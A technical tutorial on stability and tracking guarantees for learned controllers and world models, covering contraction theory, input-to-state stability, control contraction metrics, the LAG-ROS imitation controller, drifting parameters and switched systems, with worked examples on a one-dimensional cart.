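# Stability and tracking guarantees for learned controllers and world models in changing environments

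## Controllers, world models and the meanings of stability

Control theory studies how to make a physical system behave as intended by measuring it and acting on it. Autopilots, thermostats and robot arms depend on it. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote equations describing the system and used them to derive a rule for choosing actions. Increasingly, they learn one or both from data, using neural networks to choose the actions or predict what the system will do next.

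Learned controllers, like earlier ones, have to cope with physical disturbances, sensor errors and slightly wrong predictions, and we need to know whether the resulting small errors die out or grow. We can use stability theory to find out, under stated assumptions. But "stable" can mean several different properties, and the one that textbooks define first is too weak for a robot that must follow a moving path.

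### A plant with a single number as its state

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the actions still to come, determines what it does next; for a drone, that means positions, angles and velocities. The simplest interesting plant has a state of one number, say the distance of a cart from a mark on the floor:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

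Here x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) is the action. With u = 0 the offset grows by 20% per step, so an offset of 1 becomes 6.2 after ten steps and 38 after twenty. A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps the current state or observation to an action. With the policy u = −0.7x, the plant and policy form the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). The offset then halves at each step, so an offset of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten steps.

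A world model is a learned predictor of the plant. In the standard form described in the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), it takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or a sequence of future states. These states can be physical quantities, but another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), also allows pixels, objects, or a latent state, which is a compressed code learned by a network. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, counts anything from symbolic equations to video generators as a world model. Both surveys warn that a plausible-looking prediction is not necessarily useful for control, because it must also respond to the action as the plant would.

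Suppose a world model of the cart has learned the coefficient 1.1, but the plant's is 1.2. From x = 1, a planner using this model chooses u = −1.1, which the model predicts will bring the cart exactly to the mark, and zero for every later action. Executing that plan open loop, without checking the state reached, leaves the real cart at 0.1 after the first step. The offset then grows by 20% per step and reaches 3.8 twenty steps later. Recomputing the action at every step from the state actually reached, with the same model, gives u = −1.1x and the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.1x(t).

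In most tasks, the plant must do more than return to a fixed point. It must follow a reference trajectory r(t), which is a desired path over time. The tracking error is e(t) = x(t) − r(t). If there are actions v(t) that would keep the plant on the reference, so that r(t+1) = 1.2r(t) + v(t), then the policy u = v − 0.7(x − r) gives e(t+1) = 0.5e(t), and the error halves at each step however the reference moves.

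### Linearisation, LQR and MPC

Real plants are nonlinear: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with x and u now vectors. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of f, and it describes what happens to small deviations δx and δu:

δx(t+1) ≈ A δx(t) + B δu(t), with A = ∂f/∂x and B = ∂f/∂u

This is the local linearisation. For the cart, A = 1.2 and B = 1 at every state, but for a robot arm both matrices change as the arm moves.

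An eigenvalue of A is a factor by which A stretches some direction in state space without turning it (complex eigenvalues describe stretching with rotation). The spectral radius of A is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If A stays constant and its spectral radius is below 1, all deviations eventually shrink toward zero. An eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value corresponds to an unstable mode, a direction in which deviations grow unless feedback corrects them.

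The words "eventually" and "constant" are both necessary in that sentence. A single step can stretch a deviation by as much as the induced norm ‖A‖. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) notes that this norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, and it can be far larger. Along a moving trajectory, A also keeps changing. Suppose one matrix sends (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another sends (a, b) to (0, 2a). Both have spectral radius zero, and applying either one twice reduces any deviation to zero. But applying them in turn to (0, 1) gives (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0). Checking eigenvalues at each point along a path therefore does not prove that the path is stable.

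The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is one of two standard ways to turn a model into a policy. It takes a linear model and a cost that sums weighted squares of the states and actions, and returns the linear feedback with the lowest total cost. For the cart, weights of 0.56 on x² and 1 on u² give exactly u = −0.7x. With the faulty coefficient 1.1, the same weights give about u = −0.61x, and the real cart remains stable but keeps 59% of its offset at each step instead of 50%.

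Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short action sequence, executes the beginning of it, observes the new state and plans again. World models suit this scheme because they let a robot compare the predicted outcomes of candidate actions before it executes any, a use that *K-PWM* (2026) describes. Each plan is open loop, but replanning from each new state closes the loop.

### Four properties, from weak to strong

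The definitions below use two kinds of function. A class K function γ(s) is continuous, strictly increasing, and zero at s = 0. It is used for bounds that are small when the cause is small. A class KL function β(s, t) is of class K in the size s and falls to zero as the time t grows. It is used for bounds that fade with time.

**Lyapunov stability** concerns a fixed point x̄, a state at which the closed loop would stay forever. The point is stable if for every ε > 0 some δ > 0 exists such that

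‖x(0) − x̄‖ ≤ δ implies ‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ ε for all t ≥ 0.

Lyapunov stability requires only that a state starting close to the fixed point x̄ stays close. Asymptotic stability also requires the state to converge to x̄. Its global form is the inequality ‖x(t) − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̄‖, t), where β increases with the initial distance and decays to zero over time. If the bound shrinks by a constant factor per step, the stability is exponential. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the fixed point, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) likens this function to a generalised energy. For the cart under u = −0.7x, V(x) = x² works because each step reduces V by 75%.

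**Input-to-state stability** (ISS) brings in a disturbance w(t), an outside influence that the policy does not choose. The requirement is

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(max ‖w‖).

Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989. Grüne's *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property* describes it as one of the most influential concepts in the stability theory of perturbed nonlinear systems. For the cart with a push w added at each step, the bound is |x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + 2 max|w|. The factor 2 is the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⋯, because the effect of each push halves at every step.

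**Incremental input-to-state stability** compares two trajectories x and y of the same closed loop, which start at different states and receive different disturbances:

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t) + γ(max ‖w_x − w_y‖).

The definition of incremental input-to-state stability (ISS) does not involve a fixed point. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a slightly narrower version, called nominal incremental ISS, in which only one of the two trajectories being compared receives a disturbance. This suits the common case of an undisturbed planned path and a disturbed real one.

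**Contraction** is the most demanding of the four. A closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t)) is contracting if for some factor ρ < 1

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For differentiable f, this means that the induced norm of the Jacobian is at most ρ at every state. The analyst may choose the norm. In the general theory, the measure of distance may vary from state to state, and it is then called a contraction metric. The idea of contraction goes back to Stefan Banach in 1922. Davydov and Bullo list eight identical or very closely related forms of the continuous-time condition in the literature, one of them unnamed, which partly explains why results in this field can be hard to find.

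### Which property implies which

A contracting closed loop in which disturbances enter with bounded sensitivity is incrementally input-to-state stable. If a unit change in w changes the next state by at most ℓ, then

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + (ℓ/(1 − ρ)) max ‖w_x − w_y‖.

Davydov and Bullo state the continuous-time counterpart, with a convergence rate c in place of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, the discrete-time result again gives the cart's factor of 2. Incremental ISS implies ordinary ISS if the undisturbed loop has a fixed point, because y can be chosen as the trajectory that stays at that point. When the disturbance is zero, ISS reduces to asymptotic stability.

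None of these implications can be reversed without extra conditions. The loop x(t+1) = (0.5 + w(t))x(t) halves its state at each step when w is zero but diverges under a constant w of 0.6, so asymptotic stability does not imply ISS. Contraction and incremental stability differ only in the speed of convergence. In *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016) proved that, for continuously differentiable dynamics, contraction is equivalent to exponential incremental stability, provided that the distance measure may vary with state and time. Their example of slower convergence is x(t+1) = x(t)/√(x(t)² + 1). All its trajectories converge to zero, but one that starts at 1 is still at 0.1 after 99 steps, whereas the cart gets below 0.1 in four.

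Incremental stability also has a weakness, which is that it does not keep the state bounded. In another example from Tran and colleagues, the distance between any two trajectories halves at each step while all of them go to minus infinity. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives a similar example in continuous time. A guarantee that the plant stays near its reference therefore keeps the state bounded only if the reference is bounded.

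### Two trajectories that part on the way home

The remaining implication, from ISS to incremental ISS, matters most for tracking, and it also fails. Pfrommer and colleagues give a counterexample in which the state is a point in the plane. Each step multiplies the point's distance from the origin by a factor c < 1 and rotates it about the origin by an angle θ, in one direction if the point is in the right half-plane or on the dividing line, and in the opposite direction if it is in the left half-plane. The input is then added to the result.

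Each step reduces the distance to the origin by the same fraction, whichever rotation applies, so the system is exponentially ISS. Suppose c = 0.9 and θ = 0.5 radians, and two trajectories start on either side of the dividing line at the bottom, at (0.001, −1) and (−0.001, −1). The first rotates counterclockwise through the right half, and the second rotates clockwise through the left. The gap between them grows from 0.002 to 0.86 after one step, 1.36 after two and 1.45 after three, before it starts to shrink. If they start a thousand times closer, the gap after three steps is still about 1.45. No bound β that goes to zero with the initial gap can therefore hold, so the system is not incrementally stable. The two points are equally far from the origin at every step, so a Lyapunov function that measures this distance has the same value for both.

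The same structure appears when a robot passes a pillar on the left from one starting point and on the right from a point a millimetre away. Both runs reach the goal, but if one is the reference, the other has a tracking error as wide as the pillar.

One might object that the trouble comes from the artificial jump at the dividing line. This is partly right. Tran and colleagues proved that if all trajectories converge uniformly to one bounded trajectory, on a closed and bounded set that the system never leaves, and if the dynamics are Lipschitz there (no jumps, no infinite slopes), then incremental stability follows. The rotation example jumps, so the theorem does not cover it. But the theorem only provides that some bound exists, and the bound can be useless. A smooth example in Tsukamoto and colleagues makes the point:

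dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂

The distance to the origin decays as e⁻ᵗ from every starting point, so the system passes the textbook test for exponential stability. Yet a tiny sideways gap between the trajectory from (0, 10) and a neighbouring one grows at the relative rate x₂ − 1, which is positive until x₂ falls to 1. By then the gap has grown by a factor of e⁹/10, or about 810, which turns a millimetre into about 0.8 metres.

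For tracking, then, the relevant requirement is the one that Dawson and colleagues write down for a reference r(t):

‖x(t) − r(t)‖ ≤ R e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − r(0)‖, with R ≥ 1 and λ > 0

They add that a policy built to hold a fixed point can still follow a reference that moves slowly enough, though it may lag behind. For the cart, the policy u = −0.7x + 0.5r has r as its fixed point when r is constant. If r moves by d per step, the cart settles into a lag of 2d. A designer who knows the reference in advance can remove the lag with the actions v(t) introduced above, but this knowledge cannot fix a closed loop whose neighbouring trajectories separate.

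### What can change in a changing environment

The phrase "changing environment" covers at least five situations, and a theorem about one generally does not apply to the others. The table illustrates each with the cart, using u = −0.7x except in the row with a moving reference.

| Change | What is different | Effect on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reference | The path to follow; the plant stays as it was | Lag of 2d under u = −0.7x + 0.5r, if the reference moves by d per step |
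| Disturbance | An outside push at each step | Offset settles within 0.2 if pushes stay within 0.1 |
| Drifting parameters | The coefficient 1.2 rises by 0.01 per step | Offsets stop shrinking after 50 steps, when the coefficient reaches 1.7 |
| Sudden switch | The coefficient jumps from 1.2 to 1.9 | Offsets grow by 20% per step from that moment |
| States unlike the training data | Nothing in the plant; the cart enters a range where a neglected term 0.05x³ matters | Offsets beyond about 3.2 grow |

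The theory of drift is simple when the drift is slow and leaves the contraction intact. If a parameter moves the fixed point while the loop keeps contracting at rate c, Davydov and Bullo bound the eventual distance to the moving fixed point by ℓ/c² times the speed of the parameter, where ℓ is the loop's sensitivity to it. In the table, the drift reduces c, and the bound no longer applies when c reaches zero. Such a formula doesn't help with a sudden switch, which has no useful speed. Repeated switching is worse, because alternating between two stable regimes can produce an unstable system, as the pair of matrices above shows.

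Unfamiliar states are a problem specific to learned models. For states between −1 and 1, the neglected cubic term is never larger than 0.05, which modest sensor noise would hide, but at x = 4 it is 3.2. A common approach, which Tsukamoto and colleagues use as the basis for their treatment of learning-based control, is to treat the learning error as a disturbance and use contraction to bound its effect in proportion to the size of the error. The mathematics is sound, but the size of an ordinary disturbance does not depend on the policy, whereas model error depends on which states the plant visits, which the policy determines.

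### The three entries of a guarantee

A claim that a closed loop is stable, or that it tracks, should come with its assumptions, the region of states where it holds, and the size of the error that remains. Claims about the cart need all three once its motor has a limit, say |u| ≤ 1. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the motor saturates once |x| exceeds 1.43. Below that, gaps between trajectories halve at each step. Between 1.43 and 5, the cart still returns to the origin, but the Jacobian is 1.2, so neighbouring trajectories separate at first. Beyond 5, the motor is too weak to bring the cart back.

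A system can thus be stable, contracting and able to recover on different sets of states. Davydov and Bullo note that, in general, when a system contracts only locally, the conclusions of contraction analysis hold for trajectories that stay in the contracting region, so a proof must also show that the region contains a convex set that trajectories never leave.

A complete guarantee for the cart could be that |x(t)| ≤ 0.6ᵗ|x(0)| + 0.25 at every step if the coefficient lies between 1.1 and 1.3, every disturbance is at most 0.1 in size, and |x(0)| ≤ 1.4. In the worst case, one step takes the cart from 1.4 to 0.94, so it stays within the region |x| ≤ 1.4 and the motor never saturates. A disturbance of size 1 can carry the cart from 1.4 to 1.84 in a single step, outside the region, where the bound no longer applies. For a learned model, the interval from 1.1 to 1.3 must also be estimated from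 data, and data gathered between −1.4 and 1.4 support that estimate only within that range.

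## Tracking theorems for a known system

The guarantee for the cart relied on gaps between trajectories halving at every step. This rarely holds for a nonlinear plant with several state variables, because its Jacobian varies with the state and gaps may grow before they shrink. In 1998, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published a theorem that handles both difficulties, and many tracking guarantees for learned controllers build on it. The theorem requires exact equations for the plant, so the only sources of error in this section are outside disturbances and, later, a neural network's imperfect copy of a good controller.

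### From tiny gaps to whole trajectories

Take a closed loop in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x, t), with the policy already included in f. Let δx be a tiny displacement from one trajectory to a neighbouring one at the same instant. To first order it obeys

d(δx)/dt = A δx, with A = ∂f/∂x along the trajectory.

This equation is linear in δx, although A varies with time. Lohmiller and Slotine's *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* describes the method as converting a nonlinear stability problem into a linear time-varying one.

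The next step is to choose how to measure δx. Ordinary length may grow even when all trajectories eventually converge, so the theorem allows a symmetric, positive definite matrix M(x, t), the metric, which weights some directions more than others. The squared length is then V = δxᵀMδx, and the product rule gives

dV/dt = δxᵀ(dM/dt + MA + AᵀM)δx,

where dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. Now suppose that at every state and time

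dM/dt + MA + AᵀM ≤ −2λM, with λ > 0.

(For symmetric matrices, P ≤ Q means that δxᵀPδx ≤ δxᵀQδx for every δx.) Then dV/dt ≤ −2λV, so the squared length shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length at least as fast as e^(−λt).

To get from tiny gaps to finite ones, join the starting points x(0) and y(0) of two trajectories by a curve, and let every point of the curve move according to the dynamics. At time t these points form a new curve from x(t) to y(t). It consists of tiny displacements that have all shrunk, so its length under M is at most e^(−λt) times the original length. If M lies between m₁I and m₂I, with m₁ > 0, any curve is at least √m₁ times as long under M as the ordinary distance between its ends. A straight starting curve is at most √m₂ times as long. Together these give

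‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖,

which is the tracking requirement of the previous section with R = √(m₂/m₁).

A small example shows what the metric does:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 3 sin x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂

With M = I the inequality fails, because some gaps near x₂ = 0 grow at the rate 0.5. It holds everywhere with λ = 0.5 if we weight gaps in x₂ three times as heavily by setting M = diag(1, 9). Since m₂/m₁ = 9, the theorem allows a gap to triple before it shrinks, but the worst gap grows by a factor of only 1.24.

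The converse also holds, as in discrete time. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove it by constructing M from an equation along the closed loop's trajectories, so the construction is of little use to a designer who does not yet know those trajectories.

### The error that a disturbance leaves

Suppose that the plant also receives a push w(t) of size at most d, while the reference y(t) is a trajectory of the undisturbed loop. The same curve argument works if the point a fraction μ of the way along the curve receives the push μw, so that one end is undisturbed and the other gets the full push. The length L of the curve under M then satisfies

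dL/dt ≤ −λL + √m₂ d.

Contraction removes length in proportion to what is there, and the push adds at most a fixed amount per second. Solving the inequality and converting back to ordinary distance gives

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) [e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + (d/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))].

Over time the bound tends to √(m₂/m₁)·d/λ. With m₂/m₁ = 4, λ = 2 per second and d = 0.1, this limit is 2 × 0.1/2 = 0.1. If the plant starts 0.5 away from the reference, the bound starts at 1 and falls to about 0.12 after two seconds. A faster rate lowers the limit only if the metric's ratio √(m₂/m₁) grows by a smaller factor than λ. With λ = 4 per second and m₂/m₁ = 16, both have doubled, so the limit is still 0.1.

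For a robot arm with joint angles q, the inertia matrix H(q), which relates joint accelerations to torques, is a suitable metric. Tsukamoto and colleagues analyse a classical controller that uses the combined error s = (dq/dt − dq_d/dt) + Λ(q − q_d), where q_d is the reference angles and Λ > 0. The controller applies the torques that would keep s at zero on an undisturbed arm, plus a damping torque −Ks. The structure of the arm's equations then gives d(sᵀHs)/dt = −2sᵀKs, so H works as the metric for s. If the inertia lies between 1 and 4 kg·m² and K is 8 N·m·s, the ratio m₂/m₁ is 4 and the rate is at least 8/4 = 2, as in the example above. With unexplained accelerations of up to 0.1 rad/s², s is eventually at most 0.1 rad/s. If Λ is 2 per second, the angle error is then eventually at most 0.05 rad, or about 3°.

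These bounds hold only if disturbances have a maximum size. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so for that case Tsukamoto and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared error instead. This limits how often large errors occur, but any single run can still have one.

### Control contraction metrics

A designer usually starts with a plant dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u and no policy, and so needs both a policy and a metric. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, found a way to search for the metric first. Their condition concerns the directions that the input cannot affect. For every nonzero δx with δxᵀMB = 0, and every input u,

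δxᵀ(dM/dt + MA + AᵀM + 2λM)δx < 0.

The equation δxᵀMB = 0 holds for displacements that are perpendicular, under M, to every direction in which the inputs push. Feedback cannot shorten these displacements, so they must shrink at the rate λ without it, but it can make all others shrink at that rate.

But the input can also do harm. If B changes from state to state, a large u changes A, and it also moves the plant to states where M is different. Manchester and Slotine's stronger version of the condition therefore adds, for each column bᵢ of B,

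∂M/∂bᵢ + (∂bᵢ/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂bᵢ/∂x) = 0,

where the first term is the change of M in the direction bᵢ. Geometers call such a bᵢ a Killing field: flowing along it moves shapes without changing any lengths. If the inputs act with constant strength on the last few states only, the condition just means that M must not depend on those states.

The Killing-field condition was optional in the original paper, and the main theorem, which did not require it, was false as first stated. *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (Manchester and Chaffey, 2017) gives the counterexample dx/dt = −x + x²u, which passes the weaker test with ordinary length as the metric. Staying at x = 1 with u = 1 is a valid reference, but the input has no effect at x = 0, so a plant that starts there never leaves. The amendment repairs the theorem by adding a technical condition, which holds automatically if the Killing-field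 condition is met or if the columns of B are linearly independent at every state.

Given a metric M, the controller finds at each instant the geodesic, which is the shortest curve under M, from the reference state x*(t) to the actual state x(t). It starts with the reference input u*(t) and adds a correction δu = Kδx for each small displacement δx along the curve, where K = −½ρBᵀM and the gain ρ(x) is large enough. It then applies the total input reached at x(t). If M is the same at every state, the geodesic is a straight line.

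One of Manchester and Slotine's examples is simple enough to finish by hand:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂², dx₂/dt = u

The input acts only on x₂, and gaps in x₁ alone shrink at a rate of at least 1, so M = I passes the test. With ρ = 2 + 4x₂², twice the gain they list, adding up the corrections along the straight line gives

u = u* − (x₂ − x₂*) − ⅔(x₂³ − x₂*³).

All gaps then shrink at a rate of at least 0.5, from every state and for every reference the plant can follow. Feedback linearisation, an older method that cancels nonlinear terms by a change of coordinates, cannot be used for this plant because the required change is not valid at x₂ = 0.

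For larger plants, a computer has to find M. The conditions are linear inequalities in the inverse W = M⁻¹, so the search is a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is global. By contrast, the set of Lyapunov functions that some feedback can make decrease may not be convex or even connected. In a three-state test, Manchester and Slotine's search took about 0.4 seconds. They required the resulting controller to agree with LQR near the origin, and in simulation the two behaved almost identically when started from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). From (9, 9, 9), LQR diverged after about two seconds, while the contraction controller brought the plant back.

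### A neural network in place of the controller

Finding a geodesic or planning a new reference at every instant may take too long on a robot's own computer. Engineers can instead compute a contracting controller u* offline and train a network to imitate it. If u_L is the network's output, the closed loop is

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u* + B(x)(u_L − u*).

Only the last term depends on the network. If ‖u_L − u*‖ ≤ ε and ‖B‖ ≤ b at every state in a region, the imitation error acts as a disturbance of size at most bε. As long as the plant stays in the region, the bound on the tracking error tends to √(m₂/m₁)(bε + d)/λ. In the running example, with b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the imitation error raises this limit from 0.1 to 0.15.

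Sometimes the learning error grows with the tracking error, and its effect on dx/dt is bounded by ε₁‖x − y‖ rather than by a constant. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that this reduces the contraction rate from λ to λ − ε₁√(m₂/m₁). With λ = 2 and m₂/m₁ = 4, setting ε₁ = 0.5 halves the rate and doubles the final error bound to 0.2. At ε₁ = 1 the rate is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Tsukamoto and Chung (2021), in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability*, built an early system on this idea. They called it LAG-ROS, short for Learning-based Autonomous Guidance with RObustness and Stability guarantees. Its training data come from three offline computations:

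1. For many random environments, an optimiser plans a reference trajectory. It assumes values for ε and d in advance, computes the error bound r(t) from them, and keeps the plan at least r(t) away from every obstacle.
2. A program samples states within r(t) of each reference, a region called the tube.
3. For each sampled state, a convex optimisation finds the contracting input u* that departs least from the planned input. An earlier optimisation has already chosen the metric to make the eventual error bound small.

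The network then learns to map the state, local observations and time to u*. It doesn't take the reference as an input, so the robot doesn't have to plan while it moves. Tsukamoto and Chung used a network of three layers with 100 neurons, trained on 50,000 samples with a target of ε = 0.01.

They compared it in simulation with a network that imitates the planned inputs without the contracting feedback, and with the contracting controller itself, which plans during the run. In the first task, a cart had to balance a pole despite disturbances. The results are averages over 50 simulations.

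| Controller | Success rate | Control effort (integral of squared input) | Computing time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating planned inputs | 40% | 479 | 0.03 s |
| Contracting controller with online planning | 100% | 519 | 0.10 s |
| LAG-ROS | 100% | 567 | 0.03 s |

LAG-ROS thus matched the success rate of the controller it imitates in under a third of the computing time, but used 9% more effort. Its average tracking error also stayed below the predicted bound, 3.15(1 − e^(−0.6t)). This bound is loose, because it applies to a combined norm of position, angle and speeds, and half a turn of the pole is already 3.14 radians. The success test was loose too, since a run counted as a success if the state came within the current bound of its target.

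In the second task, several robots had to cross a space with circular obstacles, each relying on local observations. LAG-ROS succeeded in more than 90% of runs at every disturbance level, while the contracting controller with online planning stayed below 50% because it could plan only a short way ahead. A central planner with full information needed about 1,120 seconds of computation, against 0.047 seconds for LAG-ROS. The tube in this task had a radius of 0.125 and the rate was 0.3, so by the formula above the theorem covers a total disturbance of at most 0.0375. One run that Tsukamoto and Chung illustrate has disturbances of up to 0.4. Success under disturbances beyond the theorem's limit is experimental evidence that the controller is robust.

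Tsukamoto and Chung derive an error bound for the plain imitation network that grows as e^(Lt), where L limits how fast the closed loop's velocity can change from state to state. With L = 2 and a total disturbance of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1,000 after five seconds. The error itself can still stay small. For example, the loop dx/dt = −2x also has L = 2, and a disturbance of 0.1 never moves it more than 0.05 from zero. The 40% success rate is therefore better evidence against the plain network than the bound is.

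### Why a small error everywhere is a strong demand

The theorem requires ε, the largest imitation error over a whole region, but training reduces the average error on samples. Tsukamoto and Chung acknowledge that ε "can only be found empirically in practice", and they use the error on held-out test data. A network can have a low test error and still be badly wrong in a small part of the region, and a plant that enters that part may stay there. Demonstrations give even less information because they show the error only at states the expert visited.

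Bounding the worst-case error requires an assumption about what happens between samples. Tsukamoto and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If u* and the network have constants L₁ and L₂, and every state in the region lies within distance r of some sample, the error is at most the largest error at any sample plus (L₁ + L₂)r. Suppose both constants are 5, the network fits its samples perfectly, and the designer wants ε = 0.1. Then r can be at most 0.01. On a regular grid in a four-dimensional cube of side 1, that takes 100 million samples, 2,000 times as many as LAG-ROS used. A drone's twelve states would take about 7 × 10²⁶ samples on the same kind of grid.

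Tsukamoto and Chung prove that the error has to be small only inside the tubes around the references, which is why they sample there. The proof doesn't need to assume that the plant stays in the tube, because the plant starts inside, and as long as it has been inside up to now, the bound keeps it there. The tubes take up far less space than the full range of states, but the error must still be small throughout every tube, including those for environments that were not in the training set.

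### Where the assumptions fail

Even with a perfect copy of u*, the theorem's other conditions must hold. The reference must be feasible, meaning that some input would make the undisturbed plant follow it exactly. References planned with an inaccurate model generally are not feasible. For example, the cart from the previous section has a coefficient of 1.2, but a planner might use 1.1. To hold the cart at r = 1, that planner would prescribe v = −0.1. Under u = v − 0.7(x − r), the closed loop still contracts, with gaps between trajectories halving at every step, but the real cart settles at 1.2 instead of 1. One can treat the mismatch as a disturbance and bound its effect, provided that its size is known.

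The theorem also covers only trajectories joined by a curve that stays in the contracting region. The loop dx/dt = x − x³ contracts at a rate of at least 0.47 wherever |x| > 0.7. Two trajectories that start at 1.5 and −1.5 stay in that region forever, but one goes to 1 and the other to −1. Any curve between them crosses the middle, where nearby trajectories move apart, so the theorem does not apply to this pair. Overshoot requires the region to be larger. With m₂/m₁ = 4, a starting error of 0.5 may first grow to 1, so a certificate that holds only within 0.5 of the reference is too small.

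Input limits can prevent the feedback from correcting even small errors, because following the reference may already take most of the motor's available input. With the cart's motor limited to |u| ≤ 1, holding the cart at r = 4.75 takes u = −0.95. An error of 0.3 puts the cart at 5.05, and beyond 5 the motor is too weak to bring it back. At r = 0, the feedback would halve the same error in one step. Tsukamoto and colleagues show how to include such limits when optimising the input. If no permitted input achieves the required contraction, the optimisation relaxes that requirement, and the amount of relaxation adds a term to the error bound.

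Finally, a metric may not exist, even for a plant that is easy to stabilise at one point. Manchester and Slotine give this example:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u, dx₂/dt = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂

The policy u = −x₁² − x₂² brings every state to the origin exponentially. The plant can also rest at (3, √3) with u = 0, so that point is a feasible reference. But if x₂ starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the input, so no controller can bring the plant from there to (3, √3). Since a valid control contraction metric would make every feasible reference reachable from every state, this plant has none that covers the whole plane. Even when a metric exists, finding it can be intractable. The standard search over polynomial metrics grows exponentially with the number of states, which is one reason researchers have turned to neural networks to represent the metric as well.

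## Tracking theorems for systems that change

The tracking theorems above assume that the plant's equations never change, but batteries run down, drones pick up loads and the wind rises. The guarantees that are still possible depend on how fast the plant changes and how much the designer knows about the form of the change.

### Slow drift

Suppose the closed loop at step t is x(t+1) = f_t(x(t)), where f_t has a fixed point x̄(t), the target at that step. Every f_t contracts by the factor ρ in the same norm, and the target moves by at most Δ per step. Let e(t) = ‖x(t) − x̄(t)‖. Since f_t leaves x̄(t) where it is, contraction brings the new state within ρe(t) of the old target. The target then moves, which adds at most Δ:

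e(t+1) ≤ ρe(t) + Δ.

Applying this repeatedly gives

e(t) ≤ ρᵗe(0) + Δ(1 + ρ + ⋯ + ρᵗ⁻¹) = ρᵗe(0) + Δ(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ),

which tends to Δ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1. If the error starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.24 after ten steps and to about 0.10 after fifty. A target that keeps moving along a line at full speed can produce exactly this lag. The cart's lag of 2d in the first section is the case ρ = 0.5.

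When a parameter of the plant drifts, slower contraction lets the fixed point move farther and also makes the state approach it more slowly. If a unit change in the parameter changes the next state by at most ℓ, it moves the fixed point by at most ℓ/(1 − ρ). A parameter that drifts by p per step therefore leaves an error of at most ℓp/(1 − ρ)², the discrete-time counterpart of Davydov and Bullo's ℓ/c². With ρ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, a drift of 0.001 per step allows an error of up to 0.1.

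The derivation uses the same norm at every step. If each f_t contracts only in its own norm, the error can grow whenever the norm changes.

### Sudden switches

Consider a plant with two modes:

Mode 1: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + (π/2)x₂, dx₂/dt = −2πx₁ − x₂

Mode 2: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2πx₂, dx₂/dt = −(π/2)x₁ − x₂

Both modes are linear, so the gap between two trajectories obeys the same equations as the state. In each mode, the gap spirals inward along a shrinking ellipse, which is tall in mode 1 and wide in mode 2. Mode 1 contracts at rate 1 under the metric M₁ = diag(4, 1), and mode 2 contracts at the same rate under M₂ = diag(1, 4).

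If the plant starts in mode 1 with a gap of (1, 0) between the trajectories, the gap makes a quarter turn in half a second and becomes (0, −1.21). If the plant then switches to mode 2, the gap after another half second is (−1.47, 0). Switching every half second makes the gap grow by 21% each time, or by a factor of about 48 in ten seconds, although either mode alone would bring the trajectories together.

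Slower switching prevents this. Let μ be a number such that the squared distance under either metric is never more than μ times the squared distance under the other. While the plant stays in one mode, the squared distance under that mode's metric shrinks as e^(−2λt). At a switch the state does not jump, but the proof starts to measure with the other metric, which can multiply the squared distance by up to μ. If the plant stays in each mode for a time τ, one stay and one switch together multiply the squared distance by at most μe^(−2λτ). This is below 1 if

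τ > ln μ/(2λ).

In the example, μ = 4 and λ = 1, so the minimum dwell time is about 0.69 seconds. With one second between switches, the distance shrinks by at least 26% per cycle. The bound is tight for modes of this kind, because if a quarter turn took 0.69 seconds, switching after each quarter turn would keep the distance the same forever.

*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) proved the general theorem for any finite number of nonlinear modes. If one metric works for all modes, μ is 1 and the plant may switch arbitrarily often. *Contraction and incremental stability of switched Carathéodory systems using multiple norms* (2015) gives conditions for contraction when each mode has a different norm.

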